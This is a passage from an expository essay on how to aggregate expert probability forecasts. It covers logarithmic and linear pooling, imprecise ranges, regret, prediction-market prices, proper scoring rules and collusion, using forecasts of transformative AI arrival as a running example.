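If E and F are asked only whether it will arrive before 2030, their odds are 1 and 1/19. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.229, so the pooled probability is 18.7%, compared with 21.4% when the later years are split in two. Each expert gives "before 2030" the same probability in both cases, but they divide the remaining probability between the later periods differently. As a single outcome, "not before 2030" has a geometric mean of 68.9%. When it is split, the two parts have geometric means of 31.6% and 26.5%, which add up to only 58.1%, so "before 2030" gets a larger share of the total. If E and F had divided the later years in the same proportions, the split would have made no difference.

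The panel therefore has to choose one division and keep to it. If it pooled each period as a separate yes-or-no question, it would get 18.7%, 32.0% and 33.7%. These add up to only 84.4%, which would expose the panel to a sure loss.

The result for the middle period is also odd, because the pool gives it 42.8% when E gives it 40% and F only 25%. A weighted average of 40% and 25% cannot be above 40%, so the three-way result is not a linear pool of the two opinions, and Pettigrew's accuracy argument counts against it. The plain average has a squared distance of 0.146 from each expert's opinion, while the logarithmic pool's squared distances are 0.149 from E's and 0.175 from F's, so both experts expect the average to be more accurate. This objection does not apply to the pool of A, B and C's forecasts, because they answer a yes-or-no question and 21.5% lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

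One defence of the logarithmic pool uses a different measure of distance. Elkin and Pettigrew note that the plain average minimises the total squared distance to the experts' opinions, whereas the logarithmic pool minimises the total Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence from a pooled opinion q to an expert's opinion p is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all outcomes. For E and F, it totals 0.605 from the logarithmic pool and 0.653 from the average. But someone would have to hold the pooled opinion to expect each expert to do worse than the pool by this divergence under the logarithmic score. The experts have more reason to care about their own expectations. Even under the logarithmic score, E and F both expect a lower penalty from the average than from the logarithmic pool, by 0.026 and 0.021.

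A better defence is that agreement can be misleading. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) describes two gentlemen who each want to fight a duel because each is 85% sure that he would win. Their agreement rests on conflicting beliefs, so it gives them little reason to fight. E and F likewise agree that the middle period has at most a 40% chance, but E thinks so mainly because the AI will probably come sooner, and F because it will probably come later or never. Someone who takes both doubts seriously may well favour the middle period.

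Neyman gives an example in which logarithmic pooling is clearly right. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees no monster, and gives the beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second bed, sees no monster, and gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The linear pool gives the third bed 49.98%, as both experts do. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is much closer to what the two would think if they talked. If they pooled only their forecasts of whether the monster was under the third bed, the logarithmic pool would also give 49.98%.

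Russell and colleagues conclude in general that merging outcomes loses information, so a group should pool over the finest division it has. This also keeps its later opinions consistent. If 2030 comes without transformative AI, E will give the middle period 80% and F will give it 26.3%. The logarithmic pool of these new opinions is 54.4%, the same figure they would get by updating their original three-way pool. With linear pooling, updating the original pool gives 44.8%, but averaging the new opinions gives 53.2%.

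The monster example works because each expert has looked where the other has not. In a case from Elkin and Pettigrew that lacks this feature, two people agree on a 50% chance of rain, but one thinks heavy rain twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. Logarithmic pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the chance of a dry day to about 51.5%. If the two have seen the same forecasts and only interpret them differently, their disagreement about how hard it might rain is no reason to think a dry day more likely.

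There is also no obvious finest division for arrival dates. E and F could split the years after 2030 into decades, years or months, and each split on which they disagree raises the pooled probability that transformative AI arrives before 2030. If each gave zero probability to every later date the other thought possible, the pooled probability of arrival before 2030 would be 100%, even though F's own probability is only 5%.

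## Reporting a range instead of one number

A single number doesn't show how widely A, B and C disagreed, whether they reached it by averaging their probabilities, averaging their log odds or agreeing on a betting quotient. The panel could instead report the whole range, from 2% to 80%. An opinion expressed as a set or range of probabilities is called an imprecise probability.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

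De Finetti's bettor names one quotient and must be ready to buy or sell at it, but a bettor with an imprecise probability names one for buying and a higher one for selling. Elkin and Pettigrew follow the statistician Peter Walley, who treats the lowest probability in the set as the most the group will pay for a bet and the highest as the least it will accept to sell one. For a ticket that pays £100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035, the panel will pay at most £2 and accept no less than £80, and it will neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

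Selling a ticket on the event for £80 has the same results as buying a ticket against it for £20, so the panel will pay at most £20 for a ticket against the event. It will pay at most £2 for a ticket on the event, and therefore at most £22 for the two together, although one of them is certain to pay £100. The bookmaker who bought from A at £10 and sold to C at £70 can't exploit the panel in the same way, because he would have to sell to it at £2 and buy from it at £80.

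The set can contain just the three opinions, or it can also contain every weighted average of them. The prices are the same either way. The philosopher Isaac Levi favoured including the averages because he thought that no single compromise is uniquely rational and that the group should suspend judgement among them all. Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, gives a case where this seems wrong. If a group learns that a coin's chance of landing heads is either exactly 60% or exactly 70%, it has no reason to include 65%. Like linear pooling, including the averages also fails to preserve Bill and Sue's judgement that the coin and the weather are independent.

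Ranges cope well with new evidence. If all three experts learn of the result that multiplies their odds by four, the range becomes 7.5% to 94.1%, whether they update before or after combining their opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that no rule that produces a single number, short of dictatorship, can both guarantee this and keep the group's probability for every event within the range of its members' opinions. (On a yes-or-no question the logarithmic pool manages both, but not when there are more outcomes.)

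### Regret before the outcome

Elkin argues for ranges mainly from a condition called No Regrets. Elkin defines a member's regret as the loss that member expects from a bet before anyone knows the outcome. To a member with credence p in an event, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens is worth p pounds. If the group buys the ticket for u pounds, that member's regret is u − p, or zero if u is below p. If the group sells it for u pounds, the regret is p − u, or zero if u is above p. No Regrets requires every member's regret to be zero when the group buys at its highest buying price and when it sells at its lowest selling price.

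A linear pool gives the same price for buying and selling. If the members disagree and all have some weight, that price lies strictly between their lowest and highest credences. The least confident member then regrets buying and the most confident regrets selling, so linear pooling fails the condition.

The proof doesn't depend on how the group arrived at its price. Unless all the members agree, any single number will be too high or too low for someone. The table gives the regrets for a £100 ticket. The third row uses the experts' credences after their discussion, which were 25%, 42% and 56%.

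| Group's price | A's regret | B's regret | C's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £34 (linear pool) | £32 if it buys | £14 if it buys | £46 if it sells |
| £21.50 (logarithmic pool) | £19.50 if it buys | £1.50 if it buys | £58.50 if it sells |
| £40 (agreed after discussion) | £15 if it buys | £2 if it sells | £16 if it sells |
| Buys at £2, sells at £80 | None | None | None |

With the original credences, A's and C's regrets add up to £78 at every price from £2 to £80, so changing the price only moves regret between them. Elkin shows that a weaker condition, which a defender of averaging might accept, makes the least confident member a dictator. This condition requires that nobody regret the group's purchases but allows some members to regret its sales. The panel would have to price the ticket at A's £2, and C would then think the panel was selling it for £78 too little.

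To motivate the condition, Elkin describes a couple looking at a used car. One partner thinks it is worth the $10,000 asking price, and the other thinks it is worth no more than $6,000. They compromise on $8,000, which the second partner regrets at once. A neighbour who appraises cars then tells them it is worth at most $6,000. Elkin concludes that the partner's early regret was a warning they should have taken seriously.

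The story works because the sceptic happens to be right. If the car had been worth $10,000, the couple would have missed a bargain by refusing to go above $6,000. Elkin answers that people regret a bet they didn't make only once they know how it would have turned out. But C can already expect the panel to miss a gain of £46 if it turns down a ticket at £34, by the same arithmetic that gives A an expected loss of £32 if the panel buys. Under No Regrets, only A's expected loss counts. That may suit a group that answers only for its bad deals, but a panel advising a government on whether to prepare for something has to answer for missed opportunities too.

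### How pairs of people price bets

Elkin also argues that real groups behave as if they held ranges. The evidence comes from a type of experiment Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. One bag holds 50 red and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins if it matches. Since players can name either colour, one with a single probability for each should think the second bag at least as good as the first. But most people prefer the first, which is known as ambiguity aversion. A range can explain this. If someone's probability for each colour in the second bag runs from 30% to 70%, and they value a bet by its lowest probability, they will pay less to draw from that bag.

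Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (2007), in *An examination of ambiguity aversion*, asked 70 business students how much they would pay for six hypothetical bets with a $100 prize. Two bets used Ellsberg's bags, two were on the distance between a pair of cities, and two were on sports results. The researchers then put the students into 35 random pairs and asked each pair to agree on a price that each partner would pay for their own chance at $100.

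| Average price | Alone | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bag with 50 red and 50 white balls | $23.94 | $20.27 |
| Bag with unknown proportions | $11.21 | $10.79 |
| Distance between two American cities | $31.23 | $22.63 |
| Distance between two Chinese cities | $20.96 | $11.58 |
| Men's baseball game | $19.66 | $19.23 |
| Women's football match | $13.23 | $12.46 |

Keller and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion was about as strong in pairs as in individuals. Elkin infers that groups are even more averse to ambiguity than their members, because pairs paid less than individuals for the unknown bag. But pairs also paid less for the known bag, and the difference between the two bags was smaller for pairs ($9.48) than for individuals ($12.73). For the cities and the sports, the difference was slightly larger for pairs. Elkin also reads the data as showing a wider gap between buying and selling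 prices in groups, but Keller and colleagues collected only buying prices.

Another result from the same experiment supports Elkin better. Of the 210 prices that the pairs set, 125 were below the average of the partners' own prices and only 52 were above it. The partner with the lower price seems to have had more influence, as the least confident member does when a group with a range buys. But 23 of the 35 pairs also went below their average for the known bag, where the partners had no reason to disagree about the probability, so the pairs may just have become more cautious with money.

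Later experiments don't settle the matter. Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014), in *Group decisions under ambiguity*, found that groups of three were more likely than individuals to ignore ambiguity, the opposite of what Elkin needs. Minnich and Lange (2023), in *Ambiguity Attitudes of Individuals and Groups in Gain and Loss Domains*, found no significant difference in their main sample, though among participants who understood the experiment better, groups were more averse to ambiguity about gains. Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017), in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, call the earlier results mixed. In their experiment, taking responsibility for other people's winnings tended to make participants more averse to ambiguity. That fits the used-car story better than the results for pairs do, but it concerns how individuals choose for a group, and the participants could not talk to one another.

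### The gains a range gives up

A panel with a range of 2% to 80% refuses to trade at most prices. In the earlier example, a seller offers one ticket at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100. If the panel buys at any price up to £34, B expects it to gain £1.02 on average. B thinks £34 is too much to pay, but most of the prices the panel accepts are below the £20 B thinks the ticket is worth. If the panel buys only up to £2, the bottom of its range, B expects it to gain just £0.38. C expects £21.42 from the first policy and £1.58 from the second, so only A prefers the range. No Regrets doesn't capture this because it depends only on the highest price the group would pay, and the group will usually pay less.

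A group with a range can turn down a certain profit. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes two bets on the same event, offered one immediately after the other to someone who knows both are coming. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not the event happens.

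A person with a single credence will take at least one of the two bets, since the first is worth taking at probabilities below 60% and the second at probabilities above 40%. A and B would take the first, and C would take the second. But if the panel judges each bet by the least favourable probability in its range, the first has an expected loss of $5 (at 80%) and the second an expected loss of $9.50 (at 2%), so the panel refuses both, although every member would have accepted one. Elga concludes from this that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities.

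He considers the reply that people with a range should bet at its midpoint, which is 41% for the panel. This would secure the $5, but it brings back a single price, and the range was used because the evidence did not justify one. The midpoint is also a strange compromise for a panel, because B's opinion has no effect on it.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Here, the panel can look ahead and see that if it takes the first bet, it will also take the second, because the second turns a risky position into a sure gain of $5. It should therefore take the first. This answers Elga's case, in which the panel knows the second bet is coming, but it doesn't help with the single tickets that the panel refuses at £34.

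### Outliers and honest reports

One extreme forecast can make a range useless. Suppose 98 experts give an event a 35% chance, one gives it 1% and one gives it 99%. The average is 35.3%, but the range is 1% to 99%. Adding experts can widen a range but never narrow it, so a larger panel will often appear to know less. An expert who wants to stop the group from acting only needs to submit an extreme number.

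Elkin and Pettigrew accept this objection. They imagine pooling opinions with a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, whose view would count as much as anyone else's. The natural remedy is to give such people less weight, but a range has no weights, and Elkin and Pettigrew say it is far from certain how best to add them. If the group excludes people instead, someone must decide whom to exclude, and the group could be left with only one member's opinion.

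There is also no agreed way to reward accurate ranges. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), a scoring rule for ranges has to take account of every probability distribution in the set. Elkin and Pettigrew report a series of impossibility results showing that, under any such rule, some people will expect to score better by reporting a range other than their own, a problem the quadratic score avoids for single probabilities. Jason Konek has proposed a way around this, but the technical details are unfinished. For now, a panel that reports ranges cannot build a track record in the usual way.

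### Deciding with a range

The government still has to decide whether to spend £30 million on preparations that might save it £100 million. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two rules it could use with a range of probabilities. The first, called maximality, rejects an option only if some other option does better on average at every probability in the range. The preparations lose an average of £28 million if the probability is 2% and gain an average of £50 million if it is 80%, so the rule permits the government to do either.

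The second rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. The government's expected loss could be as high as £80 million without the preparations, but with them it loses £30 million for certain, so it should spend the money. The panel would not pay £30 for a £100 ticket on the same event, but the government already stands to lose if the AI arrives, so the preparations work as insurance.

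The rule gives a clear answer, but C's forecast alone determines it. The government would spend up to £80 million, far more than A or B thinks the preparations are worth. If a fourth expert gave the event a 99% chance, the government would spend up to £99 million.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend ranges by noting that both rules, like linear pooling, respect a unanimous preference among members who share the same values. They also suggest using a range to test whether a conclusion depends on how much weight each expert gets. They recommend choosing a method by its purpose, and a range suits a reader who wants to know how much the experts disagree.

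The panel could also report both its agreed 40% and the range of its members' credences after the discussion, 25% to 56%. If the preparations cost £20 million, the government can see from the range that all three experts would approve them. At £30 million, A would object, and the government would need the 40%, or some other single number, to decide.

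## Which pooling rule a group of bettors ends up with

Rowbottom's account has no formula for a group that cannot agree on a betting quotient. Such a group could let its members bet against one another until nobody wants to trade. The final price is a betting quotient for the whole group, and it depends on the members' credences, money and attitudes to risk. For A, B and C, with their original credences of 2%, 20% and 80%, this price can equal the linear pool, the logarithmic pool or neither.

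### Traders who maximise expected log wealth

Suppose the three trade tickets that pay £1 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035, and each starts with £1,000. Each wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means that doubling their money would be as good as halving it would be bad. Gamblers call this Kelly betting, and over a long series of bets it makes wealth grow faster than other strategies do. A trader with wealth w and credence p who can buy tickets at price π chooses the number x to maximise

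p ln(w + (1 − π)x) + (1 − p) ln(w − πx).

A negative x means selling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(p − π) / (π(1 − π)).

Every ticket that one trader buys must be sold by another, so the traders' net purchases add up to zero. Therefore w₁(p₁ − π) + … + wₙ(pₙ − π) = 0, and the price π is the average of the traders' credences weighted by wealth. If A, B and C have equal wealth, they trade at 34p. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock derive the weighted-average result in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) and use it to study how such a market learns.

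| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Sells 1,426 | Sells 624 | Buys 2,050 |
| Share of wealth at risk | 94% | 41% | 70% |
| Wealth if it arrives | £59 | £588 | £2,353 |
| Wealth if it does not | £1,485 | £1,212 | £303 |

After these trades C still has a credence of 80%, but will not pay more than 34p for another ticket. C would have almost eight times as much money if the AI arrived as if it didn't, so an extra pound would matter much less if it arrived. Weighted by C's credence, the extra pound is worth 0.8/2,353 if the AI arrives and 0.2/303 if it doesn't, a ratio of 34 to 66. A and B get the same ratio from their own figures, so all three now have a betting quotient of 0.34, which matches nobody's credence. Nau describes the betting rates of experts who trade with one another as risk-neutral probabilities, meaning credences multiplied by the relative value of money in each outcome.

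The weights in this pool are bank balances. If C had £4,000 and the others £1,000 each, the price would be 57%. Money moves towards whoever forecasts well. If the AI arrives, C ends up with 78% of the total, the same weight C would have received under Raiffa's rule for revising a linear pool. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that Kelly bettors always redistribute their wealth by Bayes' rule. They also prove that, over any series of questions, the market's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. With three equally rich traders the limit is 1.10, however many questions they bet on. The limit exists because a trader's share grows by a factor of e for every unit by which the market's penalty exceeds theirs, and a share can't exceed 100%.

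If Staffel's pollsters, Ann and Nate, were Kelly bettors, one good forecast would leave Ann with 80% of the money. They could reduce this to 65% by betting half the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor with a credence of λp + (1 − λ)π, where p is the bettor's own credence and π is the market price, so betting half gives the two equal weight. If only C bet half the Kelly amount, the price for A, B and C would fall from 34% to 24.8%.

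The price also depends on whether the experts trade before or after the evidence arrives. If they trade only after learning of the result that multiplies everyone's odds by four, the price is 50.6%. If they have already traded at 34p and still hold their tickets, the odds at which each is willing to bet rise fourfold, so they still agree and the price rises to 67.3% without new trades. Their shares of the total wealth at that price equal the weights that Raiffa's rule produced, so the weights update automatically when the experts hold open bets.

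### Traders with a fixed tolerance for risk

A trader with constant absolute risk aversion makes the same bets however rich they are, whereas one who maximises log wealth bets more when richer. The first trader's utility from y pounds is −e^(−cy), where c measures their aversion to risk and 1/c is their risk tolerance. A trader with a risk tolerance of £1,000 is indifferent to a bet with equal chances of winning £1,000 and losing about £490.

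Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, show that this trader buys

x = (1/c) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(π/(1 − π))]

tickets. The purchases must again add up to zero, so the log odds of the price are the average of the traders' log odds, weighted by risk tolerance. This is the logarithmic pool. If A, B and C each have a tolerance of £1,000, the price is 21.5%, at which A sells 2,595 tickets, B sells 89 and C buys 2,684.

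A would lose about £2,040 on these tickets if the AI arrived, compared with £941 in the first market, where nobody risks more than they own. This difference explains the veto in logarithmic pooling. If A's credence fell to zero, A would stake the whole £1,000 in the first market, and the price would fall only to 33.3%. In the second market, A would keep selling tickets at any price above zero.

Pennock and Wellman also prove that the group trades with an outsider as a single person would. Suppose an outsider offers tickets at 15p. A would sell 2,157, B would buy 348 and C would buy 3,121, so the group would buy a net 1,312 from the outsider. A single trader with a credence of 21.5% and a tolerance of £3,000 would buy the same number. The group of Kelly bettors likewise trades like one Kelly bettor with £3,000 and a credence of 34%.

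The statistician Simon French complained that nobody could say what the weights in a pooling formula measure, since calling one expert twice as good as another is a figure of speech. Pennock and Wellman answer that the weights can measure risk tolerance. This gives the weights a definite meaning, but no reason to think that experts with larger weights know more. If C's risk tolerance were four times that of A or B, the price would be 51.1%, although C would know no more about AI than before.

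Like the logarithmic pool, the market price also depends on how a group divides the possibilities. Pennock and Wellman find the same formula for tickets on two events that cannot both happen. The price of a ticket on "before 2030" would therefore rise from 18.7% to 21.4% if experts E and F could also trade tickets on the years from 2030 to 2050. Kelly bettors would set the same price in both cases.

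### Traders who bet everything they have

In parimutuel betting at racetracks, the people who backed the winner share the whole pot in proportion to their bets. A horse's price is the fraction of the money bet on it. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale treated the final odds as a consensus of the bettors' opinions. They assumed that each bettor has a fixed budget and cares only about expected winnings, and proved that exactly one set of odds leaves nobody wanting to move their money. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) shows that bettors who arrive one at a time and respond to the current odds end up at the same odds.

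With equal budgets, A and B bet everything against early arrival and C bets everything on it, so the price is 33.3%. Its closeness to the linear pool is a coincidence, since the price would still be 33.3% if A's credence were 33% and C's 34%. Each bettor stakes their whole budget on one side, however slightly they prefer it. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, give the general formula for a yes-or-no question and equal budgets. The price is the median of the n credences together with the fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For A, B and C, this is the median of 2%, 20%, 33.3%, 66.7% and 80%.

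If A and B bet without C, the price is 20%, which is B's credence, and A has no influence at all. Eisenberg and Gale themselves called such results pathological, and Pennock and Wellman blame the fixed budgets. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, nevertheless find a good deal to say for the method. Under a mild condition on the reports, it is the only way of settling bets that meets six requirements:

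- honest bettors never expect to lose;
- the organiser breaks even;
- no further bet could help one bettor without harming another;
- names do not affect payouts;
- nobody gains by betting under several names;
- nobody prefers another bettor's tickets to their own.

Under this method, bettors can sometimes expect to gain more by lying about their credences. Freeman and Pennock give an example with three bettors who have £1 each and credences of 40%, 66.7% and 80%. If all are honest, the price is 66.7% and the middle bettor expects to gain nothing. By reporting 60%, this bettor moves the price to 60% and expects to gain about 6p. No betting scheme can rule out such gains while meeting the first and third requirements and never costing the organiser money. Under the parimutuel method, however, the gains from lying disappear as the number of bettors grows.

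Chambers and colleagues find the same price in a setting where nobody places a private bet. The group averages its members' reported probabilities and divides its shared money between tickets for and against the event in that proportion. All the members want to maximise the expected logarithm of the shared wealth, but they disagree about the probability and know one another's opinions. Honest reports from A and B alone would average 11%. But A will report 0% to pull the average down, and B will report 40% to bring it back to 20%. With C included, A and B report 0% and C reports 100%, for an average of 33.3%. Chambers and colleagues prove that when members report strategically, the average always matches the parimutuel price. A panel that adopts the linear pool could therefore end up using a different rule, with reports far more polarised than its members' opinions.

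### Is a market price a probability?

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argues that theory gives little support for treating the price of a ticket as the market's probability, as people often do. He considers many traders who, like the racetrack bettors, have fixed budgets and care only about expected winnings. If their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals the proportion of traders whose credence is above it.

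A price of one third then means that a third of the traders have a credence above one third, but their average credence could be anywhere between about 11% and 56%. The average would be near 11% if two-thirds of them thought the event practically impossible and the rest had credences just over one third, and near 56% if two-thirds had credences just under one third and the rest were almost certain of the event. If traders saw the price and moved their credences part of the way towards it, the price would not change, because each credence would stay on the same side of it.

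Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that Manski's traders are an extreme case. The price equals the average credence if traders maximise log wealth and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. For other common attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that the price is usually within a percentage point of the average when credences are spread evenly over a range of ten points. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a ticket on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. The average credence implied by these two figures was close to 55% under every combination of beliefs and attitudes to risk that Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried.

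Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also replies to Manski by showing that the price depends on both risk aversion and the spread of beliefs. A, B and C are a hard case because their beliefs are widely spread. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn in a footnote that their result may fail when beliefs are very dispersed, especially if they form two camps. Economists measure caution about proportional losses by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for a Kelly bettor. If A, B and C have equal wealth and a relative risk aversion of 2, the price falls from 34% to about 30%, and at 5 it is 25.5%. As they become still more cautious, the price approaches the logarithmic pool, 21.5%, because very cautious traders make bets too small to change their wealth much, and their purchases then depend on differences in log odds. The logarithmic pool is also the price for traders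 with a fixed risk tolerance.

The price can be wrong even when traders are right on average. Brown and Lin prove this for racetrack bettors in a two-horse race whose credences follow a beta distribution. In one such case, the proportion of bettors with a credence below q in the favourite is q². Their average credence is 66.7%, but the price is only 61.8%, the value of q at which the proportion of bettors with a higher credence, 1 − q², equals q. If the average is correct, the favourite is too cheap and the other horse too expensive, a pattern that studies of racetracks often find.

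Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, find that the price also responds too little to information when traders with limited budgets start from different opinions. In the racetrack version of the running example, a result that multiplies everyone's odds by four only doubles the odds implied by the price, which rises from 33.3% to 50%.

We therefore need to know something about the traders before we can read a market price as an average. A later section covers the empirical question of how well prices predict events.

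### Experts paid by a score

An organiser can also pay experts by a proper scoring rule. Suppose a government pays a forecaster this way for a probability of transformative AI by the end of 2035. The forecaster knows nothing about AI and hires experts A, B and C, promising each a third of the score that the expert's own forecast would have earned. The forecaster's profit is the score of the submitted forecast minus the average of the experts' scores.

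Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, ask which forecast maximizes the smallest possible profit. They prove that every continuous proper score for a yes-or-no question has exactly one such forecast. Its profit is the same whatever happens and is positive unless the experts all agree. The theorem also covers questions with more than two outcomes if the score meets a further condition, which the quadratic and logarithmic scores do.

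For a yes-or-no question, let g(p) be the reward for a forecast of p if the event happens minus the reward if it does not. The profit is the same in both cases when the submitted forecast p* satisfies

g(p*) = w₁g(p₁) + … + wₙg(pₙ),

where the weights are the experts' promised shares. Under the logarithmic score, g(p) is ln p − ln(1 − p), so the forecaster should average the log odds. Under the quadratic score, g(p) is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1, so the forecaster should average the probabilities.

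The rest of the proof uses only the fact that the score is proper. Someone whose credence is p* would expect p* to score better than any other forecast, including each expert's. They would therefore expect a positive profit, and since the profit is the same in both cases, it is positive in both. Any other forecast must earn less than p* in at least one case, because otherwise the same person would expect it to score at least as well as p*.

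| Forecast submitted | Logarithmic gain if it arrives | Logarithmic gain if not | Quadratic gain if it arrives | Quadratic gain if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (linear pool) | 0.836 | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 21.5% (logarithmic pool) | 0.376 | 0.376 | −0.070 | 0.181 |
| 20% (median) | 0.305 | 0.394 | −0.093 | 0.187 |

The 0.111 is the variance of the three forecasts, or their average squared distance from 34%. (Neyman and Roughgarden's version of the quadratic score counts the error on both outcomes, which doubles it to 0.222.) The 0.376 is −ln 0.687, where 0.687 is the sum of the geometric means of the experts' probabilities for the event (0.147) and against it (0.539). The logarithmic pool divides both means by this sum so that its probabilities add up to 1, which puts the logarithm of each probability 0.376 above the experts' average logarithm for that outcome.

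Other scores lead to other pools. Under the spherical score, which Pettigrew used to test the argument for agreement, the forecast with the best guaranteed gain is 38.1%, which is higher than the forecast from either familiar pool. An organiser who prefers a certain pool can choose the score that leads to it.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) restates the theorem without the hired experts. The matching pool is the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting one expert at random. The accuracy argument for agreement left the group with a range of common credences, and this result narrows that range. A group that wants the largest guaranteed improvement must choose 34% under the quadratic score and 21.5% under the logarithmic score.

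A and C would still prefer the ends of the range. C expects a common forecast of 47% to improve the average quadratic score by 0.214, nearly twice the 0.111 that 34% guarantees. A expects a forecast of 27% to improve it by 0.151. The guarantee appeals to a forecaster with no opinion about AI, or to members who cannot agree on whose expectations to use.

The theorem takes the experts' weights as given. Neyman and Roughgarden's 2021 paper gives a method for learning them from past results when the score is bounded. Over many questions, the method's average score approaches that of the best fixed weights. The logarithmic score is unbounded, and their 2022 paper shows that one expert's extremely confident mistake can then lower the pool's score by more than it can ever regain. They recover a similar guarantee by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so that events to which an expert gives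 a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The market of Kelly bettors pools linearly, and a trader who makes a terrible forecast can lose only their own money, so the market doesn't need this assumption.

A group's final forecast can also depend on who trades last. In Robin Hanson's market scoring rules, each trader in turn replaces the current forecast and receives the resulting change in its score. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that if traders ignore one another's opinions, the final forecast is the last trader's. It would be 80% if C traded last and 2% if A did.

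### Collusion

Suppose the government hires A, B and C directly and pays each of them £10,000 × (1 − their quadratic penalty). The rule is proper, so each expects to earn most by reporting honestly. But together they can earn more if they all report 34%.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, if it arrives | £396 | £3,600 | £9,600 | £13,596 |
| All report 34%, if it arrives | £5,644 | £5,644 | £5,644 | £16,932 |
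| Honest reports, if it does not | £9,996 | £9,600 | £3,600 | £23,196 |
| All report 34%, if it does not | £8,844 | £8,844 | £8,844 | £26,532 |

Together they gain £3,336 whether or not the AI arrives, at the government's expense. C earns less than before if it arrives, and A and B earn less if it does not, so they have to agree on side payments. For example, each could receive £1,112 more than honesty would have earned them, whatever happened. If the AI arrived, A would pay £4,136 and B £932, and C would receive £5,068.

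This is a sure loss for the government, which has in effect paid three different prices for the same forecast. The arithmetic is the same as in the accuracy argument for agreement, but here the agreement also hides information that the government is paying for. It sees three reports of 34% and cannot tell what each expert believes or that they disagree.

Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that an organiser who pays every expert by the same proper score cannot prevent this collusion on a yes-or-no question. Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem includes that result as a special case. Switching to the logarithmic score would only move the colluders' common report to 21.5%. Neyman presents a class of payment contracts under which each expert still does best by reporting honestly, but the group cannot gain by colluding.

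### How much the choice matters to the panel

The sure-loss argument gave A, B and C a reason to agree on a quotient, but not on any particular one. Betting produces a definite number only once someone has fixed the members' wealth, their attitudes to risk or the rule for paying them. With the original credences, the number can determine whether the government pays for preparations that cost £30 million and might save £100 million. It would pay at the Kelly bettors' 34% or the racetrack's 33.3%, but not at the 21.5% of traders with equal risk tolerances. The difference has nothing to do with AI, so the government should not treat any of these prices as better evidence merely because people bet at it.

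The prices are nearly the same after the experts have compared their reasons. With credences of 25%, 42% and 56%, the Kelly bettors' price is 41%, the price for equal risk tolerances is 40.3%, and the racetrack price is 42%. The government would spend the money at any of these prices.

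## When the experts hold different evidence

The market prices in the last section depended on the bettors' money and their attitudes to risk, but not on whether they had seen the same evidence. Suppose two experts both start with a credence of 50% in some event. They run separate tests, and each gets a result that is four times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. Each expert's odds rise from 1 to 4, which is a credence of 80%, so the linear and logarithmic pools are both 80%. But someone who saw both results would multiply the starting odds by four twice, giving odds of 16, or 94.1%. Both pools are too close to 50% because they give 80% whether the second expert has a new result or has only read about the first one.

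The right combined forecast also depends on where the experts started. If they started from 20%, each needed stronger evidence to reach 80%. Each result must have multiplied the odds by 16, from 1/4 to 4, so the two together raise the odds to 64, a probability of 98.5%. If they started from 95%, both results counted against the event, and together they lower the probability to 45.7%.

### Dividing by the shared starting odds

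Let o₀ be the odds from which all n experts started, and let o₁, …, oₙ be their odds now. By Bayes' rule, the first expert's evidence multiplied the odds by o₁/o₀, the second's by o₂/o₀, and so on. If the pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had all of them would have odds of

o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀) = (o₁ × … × oₙ) / o₀^(n − 1).

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) derives the same formula for questions with any number of answers. The experts need to report only what they believed before and after seeing their private evidence. This helps when the evidence is hard to put into words, such as a juror's impression of a defendant's smile.

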